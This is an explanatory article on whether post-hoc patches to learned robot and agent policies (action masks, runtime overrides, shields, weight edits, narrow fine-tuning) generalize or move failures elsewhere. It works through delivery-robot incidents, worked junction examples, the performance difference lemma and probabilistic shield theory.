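# Do post-hoc patches to learned policies generalize, or do they hide failures elsewhere?

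## What is a post-hoc patch, and what counts as hiding a failure?

A post-hoc patch is a change that developers make to a trained decision-making system after they find a failure. It is meant to correct the system's behaviour in a limited set of situations without retraining the whole system. Engineers patch delivery robots, drones, self-driving cars and language models, usually because retraining would cost far more. It is hard to tell from the patch alone how far the correction extends: it may carry over to untested situations, or the failure may turn up somewhere else.

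On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot in Chicago drove into a glass bus shelter and shattered it. All three of its sensor systems had missed the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026), which also lists later updates to the company's perception software and hardware. The quick fix was new software that slows the robots down around bus shelters, as Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, described it in the University of Pennsylvania GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). Slowing down around bus shelters does not address the glass that robots may meet elsewhere.

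### Policies, states and rewards

At each step, a delivery robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, its speed, the colour of the traffic light and whatever else its sensors register. It then takes an *action*, such as driving on, slowing down or turning. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action based on the state, and it often gives a probability for each action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose *weights*, its adjustable numbers, determine its output for each state.

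In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that developers define: positive for a finished delivery, strongly negative for a collision, slightly negative for each second lost. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. The quantity to maximize is the expected *return*,

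$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Other policies learn by imitating demonstrations, but the vocabulary of states and actions stays the same.

A policy can have a good average return and still behave terribly in rare states, which engineers call edge cases. Each action also helps determine the next state, so a patch that corrects the robot at one street corner changes where it goes next.

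### Where a patch acts

The obvious remedy for a bad policy is to *retrain* it, from scratch or from an earlier version, on a broad set of situations that now includes the failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give three reasons why developers avoid this. Retraining can take days or weeks even for a modest image-recognition network, the original training data may be private or lost, and retraining may change anything in the network, which can introduce new errors. A patch leaves most of the system unchanged, and patches differ mainly in which part they change.

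An *action mask* stops a policy from choosing forbidden actions without changing the policy's weights. If "cross here" is forbidden, the mask sets its probability to zero before the policy chooses, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they sum to one.

A *runtime override* lets the policy choose and then, if necessary, substitutes something else. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic version as

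$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the check } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's choice in state $s$, $\varphi$ is a safety check, and $\psi$ supplies the replacement, which can come from a backup controller or a person. A less intrusive variant uses the permitted action closest to the policy's choice. A person can also choose an unsafe action. Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics robot also hit a Chicago bus shelter. Coco blamed poor light and a remote operator, who had steered around a post and through the shelter.

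A *shield* is distinguished by its use of a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to an unsafe state. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing it either before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions, as a mask does. One placed after the policy replaces unsafe choices, as an override does, and can be added to a policy that has finished learning.

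A *weight edit* changes the network's own parameters. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, repair a large policy for simulated robot arms. In one task the arm swung a hammer at a block, missed by a few centimetres and froze. The agent looked for a pattern of internal activity that marked this stuck state, then rewired two almost inactive neurons, one for each arm, so that the pattern would trigger a nudge towards the block. Each of the successful edits changed about 6,000 of the policy's 3.35 billion parameters.

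*Narrow fine-tuning*, further training on examples of one particular failure, falls between a patch and retraining. Like a patch, it is meant to fix only that failure, but the training can change weights that the policy's other behavior depends on. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the resulting loss of performance on unrelated inputs *drawdown*. *AeroRSI* (2026), on drones that follow spoken or written directions, describes one way this happens. Repaired flights contain many turns, so a policy trained only on repairs starts turning too often elsewhere. The paper proposes mixing in states from successful flights that needed no repair. A broader mixture makes the procedure more like retraining.

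### Finished policies and policies that learn with the patch

Some developers attach a shield to a *frozen* policy, whose weights no longer change, while others keep the shield in place as the policy learns. The same shield can have quite different effects in the two cases, so results from one do not carry over to the other.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured both on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. Their safety filter, a shield in the sense above, checks each command against a model of the drone and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. Out of a maximum return of 250, a policy trained without the filter, and without any penalty for breaking the limits, scored 222 on its own and 200 with the filter on. A policy trained with the filter scored 214 with it and 31 without it.

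Part of the drop from 222 to 200 came from the safety limits themselves, because the permitted space was slightly smaller than the figure of eight. But the second policy reached 214 under the same limits, so perhaps two thirds of the loss came from a poor fit between the finished policy and its new filter. This split is rough, since the scores varied by 14 to 17 points around these averages. The collapse to 31 is a different problem, which Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call *dependence*, meaning that the agent needs the override to behave safely and successfully. In one of their simulated spacecraft-docking tasks, agents that had trained with an override docked in 92% of attempts with it and 34% without it. Dependence did not always develop. Agents balancing a pendulum did equally well with or without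 the override, and within the docking task the outcome varied with the random seed.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with a suitable filter, a learning algorithm that ignores the filter can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraints. The proof assumes that the policy keeps learning inside the filtered environment, so it does not apply to a frozen policy, which cannot adapt to the filter.

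### What can come of a patch

In the best case, the correction *generalizes*, meaning it also works in similar states that were not used to build it. One of the robot arms that Coelho and Solowjow studied had to press a bell, but in about one run in ten its gripper hovered just above it. They finalized an edit that lowered the gripper, then tested it on 300 new scenes. Success rose from 87.3% to 96.7%, and hovering failures fell from 11 to 2. A reversed edit, which raised the gripper, produced more hovering, so the gain was not due to chance. The new scenes came from the same simulator and the same task, so the result is little evidence that the edit would work on a real bell.

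A correction may also *hold only where it was tested*. Suppose a delivery robot is patched to slow down wherever its map shows a bus shelter. It passes every shelter safely but drives into a glass shop door at full speed.

A *persistent failure* is the original failure when it still occurs after the patch. One robot arm gripped a can too high and dropped it while lifting. The patch lowered the arm's approach, as intended, but not by enough. Success rose from 38% to 41% over 200 new scenes, which could be chance. Persistence can be harder to spot when a patch improves an intermediate measure but the task still fails, as happened with some recovery rules in the simulated manipulation tasks of *Kintsugi* (2026).

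In a *masked failure*, the faulty tendency remains in the policy and shows when the patch is absent or does not trigger. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on red. A bus driver braked hard and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The operator, Starship Technologies, said its robot had misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the lights. It rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Rerouting was a sensible first step, but in effect it masked the failure at one junction and would not by itself prevent the same error at another with a bright advertisement behind the lights.

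Weight edits can also hide failures. After the hammer edit, the arm recovered from 48% of misses instead of 22%, but the edit did not teach it to aim, and the arm still freezes as before where the edit does not trigger.

A *displaced failure* is one that a patch causes in another state, task or measure. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes an agent doing household chores in a simulation, ALFWorld, where a second AI model wrote runtime rules to correct the agent's mistakes. In one batch of ten tasks, the number completed successfully fell from seven to zero. The rules forced actions based on a guess about how far the task had progressed, so when the agent had to collect two objects before placing them, it put the first one down too early. The frozen agent had got this right before the rules were added. Over 500 tasks, the patches reduced the success rate from 41.6% to 35.4%. Displacement into another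 measure is easier to overlook. For example, a patched delivery robot might no longer hit glass but drive so slowly along every pavement that its deliveries are late.

These labels overlap. The robot at the shop door has a correction that works only where it was tested, and its crash also exposes a masked failure. A shield can work in every state the robot meets and still leave a faulty policy underneath. That policy is harmless as long as the shield stays on and has an accurate model of the environment.

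### Why one score cannot tell them apart

A success rate reports a net change:

net gain = cases fixed − cases newly broken

The three robot-arm edits that clearly worked show how many new failures a net improvement can hide. Coelho and Solowjow ran the old and new policies on identical scenes, so we can count both the failures each edit fixed and the ones it introduced.

| Task | New scenes | Success before and after | Fixed | Newly broken | Earlier successes lost |
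|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 200 | 56.5% → 70.5% | 41 | 13 | 11.5% |
| Bell | 300 | 87.3% → 96.7% | 29 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Basket | 505 | 67.7% → 84.4% | 121 | 37 | 10.8% |

The hammer and bell edits each gained exactly 28 scenes. One broke a single scene that had worked before, and the other broke about one in nine such scenes. Some of the broken scenes may not reflect a systematic side effect, because a robot that was already close to failing can fail after any small disturbance. Counting how many scenes a random edit of the same size breaks would give a baseline. Still, a developer who saw only the success rates would not know there was anything to investigate. The same pattern appears outside robotics in *Trace2Skill* (2026), where the patches are additions to an AI agent's written instructions for spreadsheet work. One step fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke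 46.

A perfect score can be just as ambiguous. If the patched delivery robot passes 100 bus shelters without a crash, it may now handle glass in general, or only at mapped shelters. It may also be causing problems on streets the test left out. Three further kinds of evidence help distinguish these possibilities.

Results on similar cases, such as shop doors, glass railings and shelters in the rain, show whether the correction generalizes. These cases have to be new, because developers who revise a patch until it passes a set of scenes have fitted it to those scenes. Results on unrelated cases show whether the patch has made anything worse elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur define a good repair as one that makes the network right on inputs similar to the repaired ones and leaves its behavior on dissimilar ones unchanged. For a robot, the check on unrelated cases has to cover whole journeys, because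 a patch that changes the action in only a few states can still send the robot into streets it rarely visited before.

Results with the patch switched off need more careful reading. Switching off a mask, shield or override on a frozen policy necessarily restores the old behaviour, which confirms that the fault is still there but doesn't show how far the patch's effects extend. The comparison is more useful for failures in unexpected places. If the robot gets stuck on a distant street with the patch on, and repeated runs without it go smoothly, the patch is the likely cause. For a weight edit, switching the patch off means restoring the old weights. If the policy learned with the patch in place, switching it off tests whether the policy depends on the patch. The ordinary score can't show this because developers always measure it with the patch on.

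## Why can correcting one action cause a failure in another state?

When a patch makes a delivery robot turn left where it used to drive straight, the robot ends up on a different street, where the old policy takes over again. If such streets were rare in training, the policy may handle this one badly. A correct turn can therefore lead to a crash later in the route.

A policy learns mostly from the states it visits, so rare states get little training. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust the weights to raise the average return, and each state counts in proportion to how often the current policy visits it. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-state example in which training makes this imbalance worse. The agent begins by spending 20% of its time in one state. Learning in the other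 state makes it stay there longer, until it spends as little as one ten-millionth of its time in the first state and learning in that state almost stops.

A neural network may still do well in a state it didn't encounter in training if that state resembles ones it did. But neither training nor a good average return guarantees this.

### Compounding errors

Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert, ran into this problem early. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a textbook chapter, starts with Dean Pomerleau's driving experiments of the late 1980s, in which a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images paired with a human driver's steering. A human driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contain few images from near the edge. After one small mistake, the vehicle drifts and the camera images no longer resemble the training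 data. The network then steers worse, and the vehicle drifts further.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly a policy's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a policy runs for $T$ steps and picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states that the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on later states, we would expect about $T\epsilon$ of them. But a single mistake can put the policy in unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes for up to $T$ further steps. Since the chance of a first mistake is about $T\epsilon$, the expected number of mistakes can grow as $T^2\epsilon$.

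This is an upper limit, though some problems come fairly close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one such problem, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous item. In training, the program always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction. At an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula for this case gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if the mistakes were independent.

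The damage from a wrong action depends on whether recovery is possible. Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon contains a second bound, $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. Similarly, a patched robot's detour should be less dangerous if it soon rejoins familiar streets.

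The remedy in that paper is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The current policy drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection and repeat. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. A policy trained only on the expert's driving did not improve with extra laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, that policy fell off three or four times a lap. After 15 rounds of training, the DAgger policy never fell. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that had only copied the expert often got stuck against one, where it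 had no example to follow.

A patch, like a mistake, makes the robot depart from what the policy would have done. The robot may then reach a state the policy wasn't trained on, even if the new action is better than the old one.

Training a policy on the states it reaches itself doesn't solve everything either. The same chapter describes a drone, trained with DAgger to fly between trees, that would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while dodging another. Each dodge was sensible given what the camera showed. The drone crashed more because it lacked memory than because it lacked training data, but a patch that added one more dodge could cause the same kind of crash.

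### A junction with a detour

Suppose that 20% of a delivery robot's journeys reach junction A, where the policy's usual action fails 10% of the time, and that the robot never fails anywhere else. Its total failure rate is then $0.20 \times 0.10 = 2.0\%$.

The developers add a runtime override that forces a detour at A into a side street, state B, where the robot has never been. The policy is frozen, and it fails in B 8% of the time. The table shows the results over 10,000 journeys, along with a worse case in which the policy fails in B 15% of the time.

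| | Journeys reaching A | Failures at A | Failures in B | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Patch, policy fails in B 8% of the time | 2,000 | 0 | 160 | 1.6% |
| Patch, policy fails in B 15% of the time | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |

In both cases the patch eliminates every failure at junction A. In the milder case it removes 200 failures there but causes 160 in B, a net reduction of only 40. In the worse case it causes more failures than it removes. The patch reduces total failures only if the failure rate in B is below 10%, which was the rate at A before the patch. The old logs contain no visits to B, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

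### The performance difference lemma

Counting journeys works for one junction. With several patched states, or one the robot can reach more than once, we need a general formula, such as Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as expressing the difference in value between two policies through differences in their single-step actions. Kakade and Langford proved it for discounted reward, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a version for episodes of fixed length. A version for failure rates can be proved in a few lines.

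Assume that every journey ends, either in failure or in success. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that the old policy fails at some point after reaching state $s$. In a failed end state $V$ is 1, and in a successful one it is 0. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of failure if the robot first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the old policy chooses everything after that. Then $Q(s,a)$ is simply the average of $V$ over the states that can come next:

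$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

Now let the *patched* policy make a journey through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The value of $V$ at the end equals its value at the start plus all the changes along the way:

$$V(s_T) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

Take the average over many such journeys. On the left, $V(s_T)$ is 1 for each failed journey and 0 for the rest, so its average is the new failure rate, $F_{\text{new}}$. On the right, $V(s_0)$ averages to the old failure rate, $F_{\text{old}}$, because journeys start in the same places with or without the patch. And once we know the state and the action at step $t$, the average of $V(s_{t+1})$ is $Q(s_t,a_t)$. This gives

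$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_{t} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

where "new" means that the average is over journeys with the patch on. In a state without a patch, both policies choose each action with the same probability, and $Q$ averaged over those choices is exactly $V$. Those terms cancel, and only the patched states remain:

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_{t:\ s_t \text{ patched}} \big(Q(s_t,a_{\text{patch}}) - V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

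For the junction, $V(A) = 0.10$, and $Q(A,\text{detour})$ is the failure rate in B. The two cases come to

$$0.20 \times (0.08 - 0.10) = -0.004$$

$$0.20 \times (0.15 - 0.10) = +0.010$$

These changes take the total from 2.0% to 1.6% and to 3.0%, as in the table. State B has no term of its own because there is no patch there. Its risk is included in $Q(A,\text{detour})$, which covers everything that can happen between the detour and the end of the journey. The developers need this number to judge the patch, and they can't get it by watching the robot at A.

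The average also has to use the *new* policy's visits. Kakade and Langford call the gap between the states one policy visits and the states another visits a "measure mismatch". At our junction there is none, since a patch can't affect anything before it first acts, and the robot reaches A in 20% of journeys either way. But suppose that half of the robots that get through B arrive back at A, where the override sends them round again. With the milder failure rate of 8% in B,

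$$Q(A,\text{detour}) = 0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.126$$

Visits to A rise from 0.20 per journey to $0.20/(1-0.46) \approx 0.37$. The failure rate rises by about $0.37 \times 0.026 \approx 0.0096$, to 2.96%. Developers who used the 0.20 from their old logs would have predicted 2.52%, even if they knew everything about B.

Training can keep this mismatch small by changing the policy only a little at a time. Kakade and Langford mix a new policy into the old one, choosing the new one with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step. In their bound, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, while the penalty for the mismatch shrinks roughly with $\alpha^2$, so an estimate based on the old visits is good enough when $\alpha$ is small enough. A typical patch is much more abrupt because it replaces the old action every time it applies.

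A patch that changes how often an agent visits each state can also make components that the developers never touched less reliable. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study agents whose cameras sometimes misread the scene. A new control policy changes how often each state occurs, but not the chance of a misreading within each state. Suppose a robot misreads 1% of ordinary traffic lights and 10% of lights in front of bright advertisements. If 5% of the lights it encounters are in front of advertisements, it misreads 1.45% overall. If a patch reroutes it so that half the lights are in front of advertisements, it misreads 5.5%, with the same camera and perception software. A safety check that developers calibrated on the old average can then lose its guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this by estimating error rates separately for each state,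 although those rates can also shift when conditions change after deployment.

### Too late to brake

So far the patch has acted at the point where the failure occurs. Often that is too late. Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a road too narrow for swerving, with a broken-down van ahead. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}$$

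to stop. At 24 metres the car hasn't touched anything, but it will hit the van whatever the controller does. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the term *losing set* for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. The set includes the collision itself and, working backwards, every state in which each available action leads into the set.

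Suppose the controller picks an action ten times a second, so the car covers two metres per step. If a patch blocks only actions that lead to a collision at the next step, the car would start braking two metres from the van and still hit it at about 19 metres per second. The patch would need to correct an action about a dozen steps earlier. In the lemma's terms, every state in the losing set has $V(s) = 1$ and $Q(s,a) = 1$ for every action, so the difference is zero and a patch there changes nothing.

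A short-sighted patch can also move the car into the losing set from a state outside it. Suppose the policy drives too close to a cyclist, and the patch makes the car swerve into an empty lane that ends at a barrier 15 metres ahead. The car hits nothing at the next step, and the patch passes any test that covers only the cyclist. Less than a second later, the car hits the barrier, and the log records a crash in a different place with a different cause.

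State B in the junction example is outside the losing set. The frozen policy gets through it 92% of the time, and a better policy might always get through. Retraining can therefore reduce the failures in B. Once a system is in the losing set, no policy can prevent failure, so the failure has to be prevented by an earlier action. Kresse and colleagues note that finding the set's exact boundary can take an impractical amount of computation, and that for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can do it in every case. Their repair method searches backwards from the failure for a point where a safe action still exists.

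Some developers instead train a model to predict what will happen next, and use it to estimate which states make failure unavoidable. This model has the same weakness as the policy, because it also learned from a limited set of states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an example in which a simulated car had to avoid two forbidden regions, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. The model predicted that a car driving into that region would jump to a safe spot elsewhere, so a safety filter relying on the model would have allowed the action.

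Seo and colleagues' remedy is to train several predictors and treat a state as unsafe when they disagree too much. If the threshold is too strict, the filter treats familiar situations as dangerous and restricts the robot unnecessarily, while a threshold that is too loose lets unfamiliar dangers through. They set the threshold using recorded runs held out of the model's training.

### When the patch changes the weights

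A weight edit can cause failures elsewhere in a second way, because a network uses the same weights in many states. Take a single layer that multiplies its input, a row of numbers $k$, by a table of weights $W$. The smallest change to the weights that adds a correction $v$ to the output for $k$ is

$$\Delta W = \frac{k^{\top} v}{k \cdot k}$$

For any other input $x$, the output then changes as well, by

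$$x\,\Delta W = \frac{x \cdot k}{k \cdot k}\, v$$

If the layer's inputs in two states overlap by 90% on this measure, a correction meant only for the first state changes the layer's output in the second by 90% as much. If the inputs don't overlap, the output in the second state stays the same.

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, used a version of this formula that handles many inputs at once. Their robot arm had to put a cube and then a banana into a bowl, but it tended to let go of the cube too early. They recorded 21 of these bad decisions and tried the correction in different parts of the policy. They tested each edit on the recorded decisions and in 64 complete runs not used for editing. A separate AI editor, Claude Opus, wrote the version with a gate, which limits when the edit acts.

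| Where the edit was made | Bad decisions removed, of 21 | Successful runs, of 64 | Runs fixed | Runs newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 5 | – | – |
| Output layer | 19 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Output layer, with a gate | 21 | 30 | 28 | 3 |
| Network that generates the movements | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Network that reads the images and instruction | 21 | 55 | 50 | 0 |

All four edits give excellent results on the recorded decisions, but the number of successful runs ranges from 0 to 55. The plain edit to the output layer pushed the gripper towards closing almost as strongly on the way to the banana as at the bad release. In 94% of runs the gripper closed during the first batch of movements, before the arm had reached anything. The resulting change in the states the arm visited also contributed to the failures, since an arm with a closed gripper is in a poor state for picking up a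 cube. The small numbers of newly broken runs are weaker evidence, because rerunning a policy with unchanged weights flipped about a third of the paired outcomes.

Ordinary training updates also have widespread effects. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) examines agents learning to play Atari games with DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the highest. A single update, based on 32 recorded steps, changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of all states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Most of these changes were harmless. In Pong, about 5% of the preferred actions still changed with each update after the agent's scores had levelled off. The effect was much smaller when a linear model replaced the deep network. *Forgetting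 is Everywhere* (2025) likewise finds that deep learning systems, including reinforcement learning agents, commonly lose some of what they had learned when they learn something new. These results concern training rather than targeted edits, but they make it unwise to assume that a weight change will affect only the states developers intended.

A mask or an override on a frozen policy leaves the weights unchanged, so the network gives each action the same probability as before in every unpatched state. (If the policy has a memory, its contents count as part of the state.) Any new failure must then come from a change in how often the policy visits each state. If the policy keeps learning with the mask or override in place, its weights change, and its action probabilities in unpatched states are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. The lemma still holds for a weight edit, but "patched states"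 must then include every state in which the edit changed the action probabilities, intentionally or not.

### When displacement cannot occur

The lemma also implies that an override on a frozen policy is harmless if $Q(s,a_{\text{patch}}) = 0$ in every patched state, because no failure can then follow after the patched action. For example, suppose the robot at junction A waits for a long gap in the traffic instead of taking the detour, then crosses into its usual street, where it never fails. This patch removes all 200 failures and causes no new ones.

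A weaker condition is that $Q(s,a_{\text{patch}}) \le V(s)$ in every patched state. The total failure rate then can't rise, but failures can still move to other states, as they do when the robot fails in B 8% of the time. Either condition has to hold in every patched state that the robot can reach with the patch on, including states it never reached without it.

A patch also can't move failures elsewhere by changing which states are visited if actions have no influence on what comes next. For example, when a network labels unrelated photographs, its answer for one doesn't affect which one follows, so correcting that answer can cause a failure on another photograph only through shared weights. For controllers, Kresse and colleagues can rule out the effect of shared weights by using a design that divides the states into cells and allows an exact change to one cell at a time. Even then, the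 car may arrive in a cell where its unchanged action is a bad one.

This analysis covers one kind of failure at a time. If a robot stops permanently at junction A, $Q$ is zero for collisions because the robot can't crash later, but it also fails to make its delivery. The same derivation works for other measures, such as expected minutes of delay, if $V$ and $Q$ are defined that way. If the detour takes three minutes longer than the old route and 20% of journeys use it, the average delivery arrives 0.6 minutes later, even if the robot never crashes in B.

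## When does a shield make the whole policy safe?

Testing can rarely show that a patched action won't lead to a failure, because the failure may come much later and somewhere else. With a shield, developers instead specify what must never happen and what the environment can do, and a program calculates which actions are safe to allow.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned policy opens and closes the inflow valve to keep energy use as low as possible.

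The developers start with a *safety specification*. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A rule is a safety rule if every violation shows up within a finite time.

The next requirement is a model of the environment, which can be crude but has to include everything the real environment might do. Here, each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. The model omits probabilities and the heater's energy use.

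A program then combines the specification and the model into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment can do anything the model permits, and the controller responds with an action. The program works backwards from the states that break the specification to find the losing set, which is every state from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states form the *winning region*.

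The finished shield blocks any action that could lead out of the winning region. It stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres. It allows the policy to close the valve only when the tank holds at least four litres, because three could drain away before the valve can open again.

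A shield placed after the policy must also replace each action it blocks. The basic construction substitutes an arbitrary safe action, but if the policy ranks its actions, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

### Why a one-step check is enough

The shield checks only one step ahead, but its guarantee covers the whole run. Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, since a state with none would be in the losing set. Every allowed action leads to another state in the region, whatever the environment does within the model. Because this holds at every step, a system that starts in the winning region never leaves it, and no state in the region breaks the specification.

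This argument holds for any policy, whether it is frozen, still learning or acting at random. As long as the shield stays on, the specified failure can't reappear in another state, because the agent never reaches a state where it could happen.

The guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the tank springs a leak and loses three litres a second. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their construction treats an observation that the model rules out as a win for the controller. From then on, the shield allows every action and no longer protects the tank. Developers would be wise to attach an alarm to such observations.

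A model that is too cautious can make the shield block safe actions. The shield blocks an action if the model contains any course of events that would make a violation unavoidable, even if those events could never occur in reality.

### When some risk is allowed

A classical shield of this kind blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a public street, that could rule out almost every action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a classical shield in a simulated corridor with a slippery floor and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety.

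Developers may prefer to accept a small total risk. A *δ-shield* tries to do this with a local threshold. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest chance of failure that any policy could achieve from state $s$, and let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the chance if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the unavoidable risk, but several such increases can add up. One of Heck and colleagues' examples works like a delivery route with two optional shortcuts, each with a 10% risk, followed by a final stretch with an unavoidable 10% risk. If the limit for the whole journey is 20%, taking one shortcut is acceptable because the total risk is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, but taking both raises it to $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, which exceeds the limit.

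At each shortcut, $V_{\min} = 0.10$ and $Q_{\min} = 0.19$. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts and the robot exceeds the limit, while with δ = 0.6 it blocks both, even though the robot could safely take one. No value of δ allows only one, because the values are the same at both shortcuts. The shield would have to track whether the robot has already taken one.

### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

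Memory solves the shortcut problem, but not every problem of this kind. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with just five states in which no shield can do both of the following:

- keep every policy within the limit
- leave every policy alone that is already within the limit.

With a limit of zero, a classical shield does both.

The junction from the earlier example illustrates the proof. Suppose 20% of journeys reach junction A and another 20% reach a similar junction, C, but no journey reaches both. At either junction, crossing at once fails 10% of the time, and waiting for a long gap in the traffic never fails. The company accepts a total failure rate of 2%.

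| Policy | Failure rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once at A, wait at C | 2% | Yes |
| Wait at A, cross at once at C | 2% | Yes |
| Cross at once at both | 4% | No |

A safe shield must stop the policy that crosses at once at both junctions, so it must intervene at A or at C. If it intervenes at A, it also overrules the policy that crosses at once only at A, because the two policies behave identically on a journey to A. If it does not intervene at A, it must intervene at C, where it also overrules the policy that crosses at once only at C. Either way, it overrules a policy that was within the limit.

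The difficulty arises because the limit applies to all journeys together, while the shield observes only one at a time. On the way to A, it has no information about what the policy would have done at C.

The theorem covers shields that must work for any policy. Developers who patch a frozen policy can calculate what that policy does at both junctions and intervene only where necessary, though they still need an accurate model to do so.

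### Staying within a risk limit

Heck and colleagues propose three ways to live with this result. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on every journey other than the present one. It adds up the extra risk the policy has taken so far,

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\left(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\right)$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the chance of getting as far as step $k$ by that path. It intervenes once the sum exceeds the limit minus the unavoidable risk. Crossing at once at A adds $0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02$, which just fits. The same is true at C, so the shield allows both and the failure rate is 4%.

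The *pessimistic shield* is designed for the worst case on the other journeys. It blocks the crossing at A because the policy might cross at once at C and use up the whole 2%. It blocks the crossing at C for the same reason. With this shield, no policy exceeds the limit, but the robot has to wait everywhere.

A *saturated shield* can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. For example, it might allow crossing at once at A and never at C. There are usually many saturated shields, and the theory doesn't determine which to choose. Heck and colleagues approach one by starting with a classical shield and going through logged decisions one by one. They permit each decision if even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the decisions. If the log begins with journeys to A, they use up the allowed risk and every robot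 at C has to wait.

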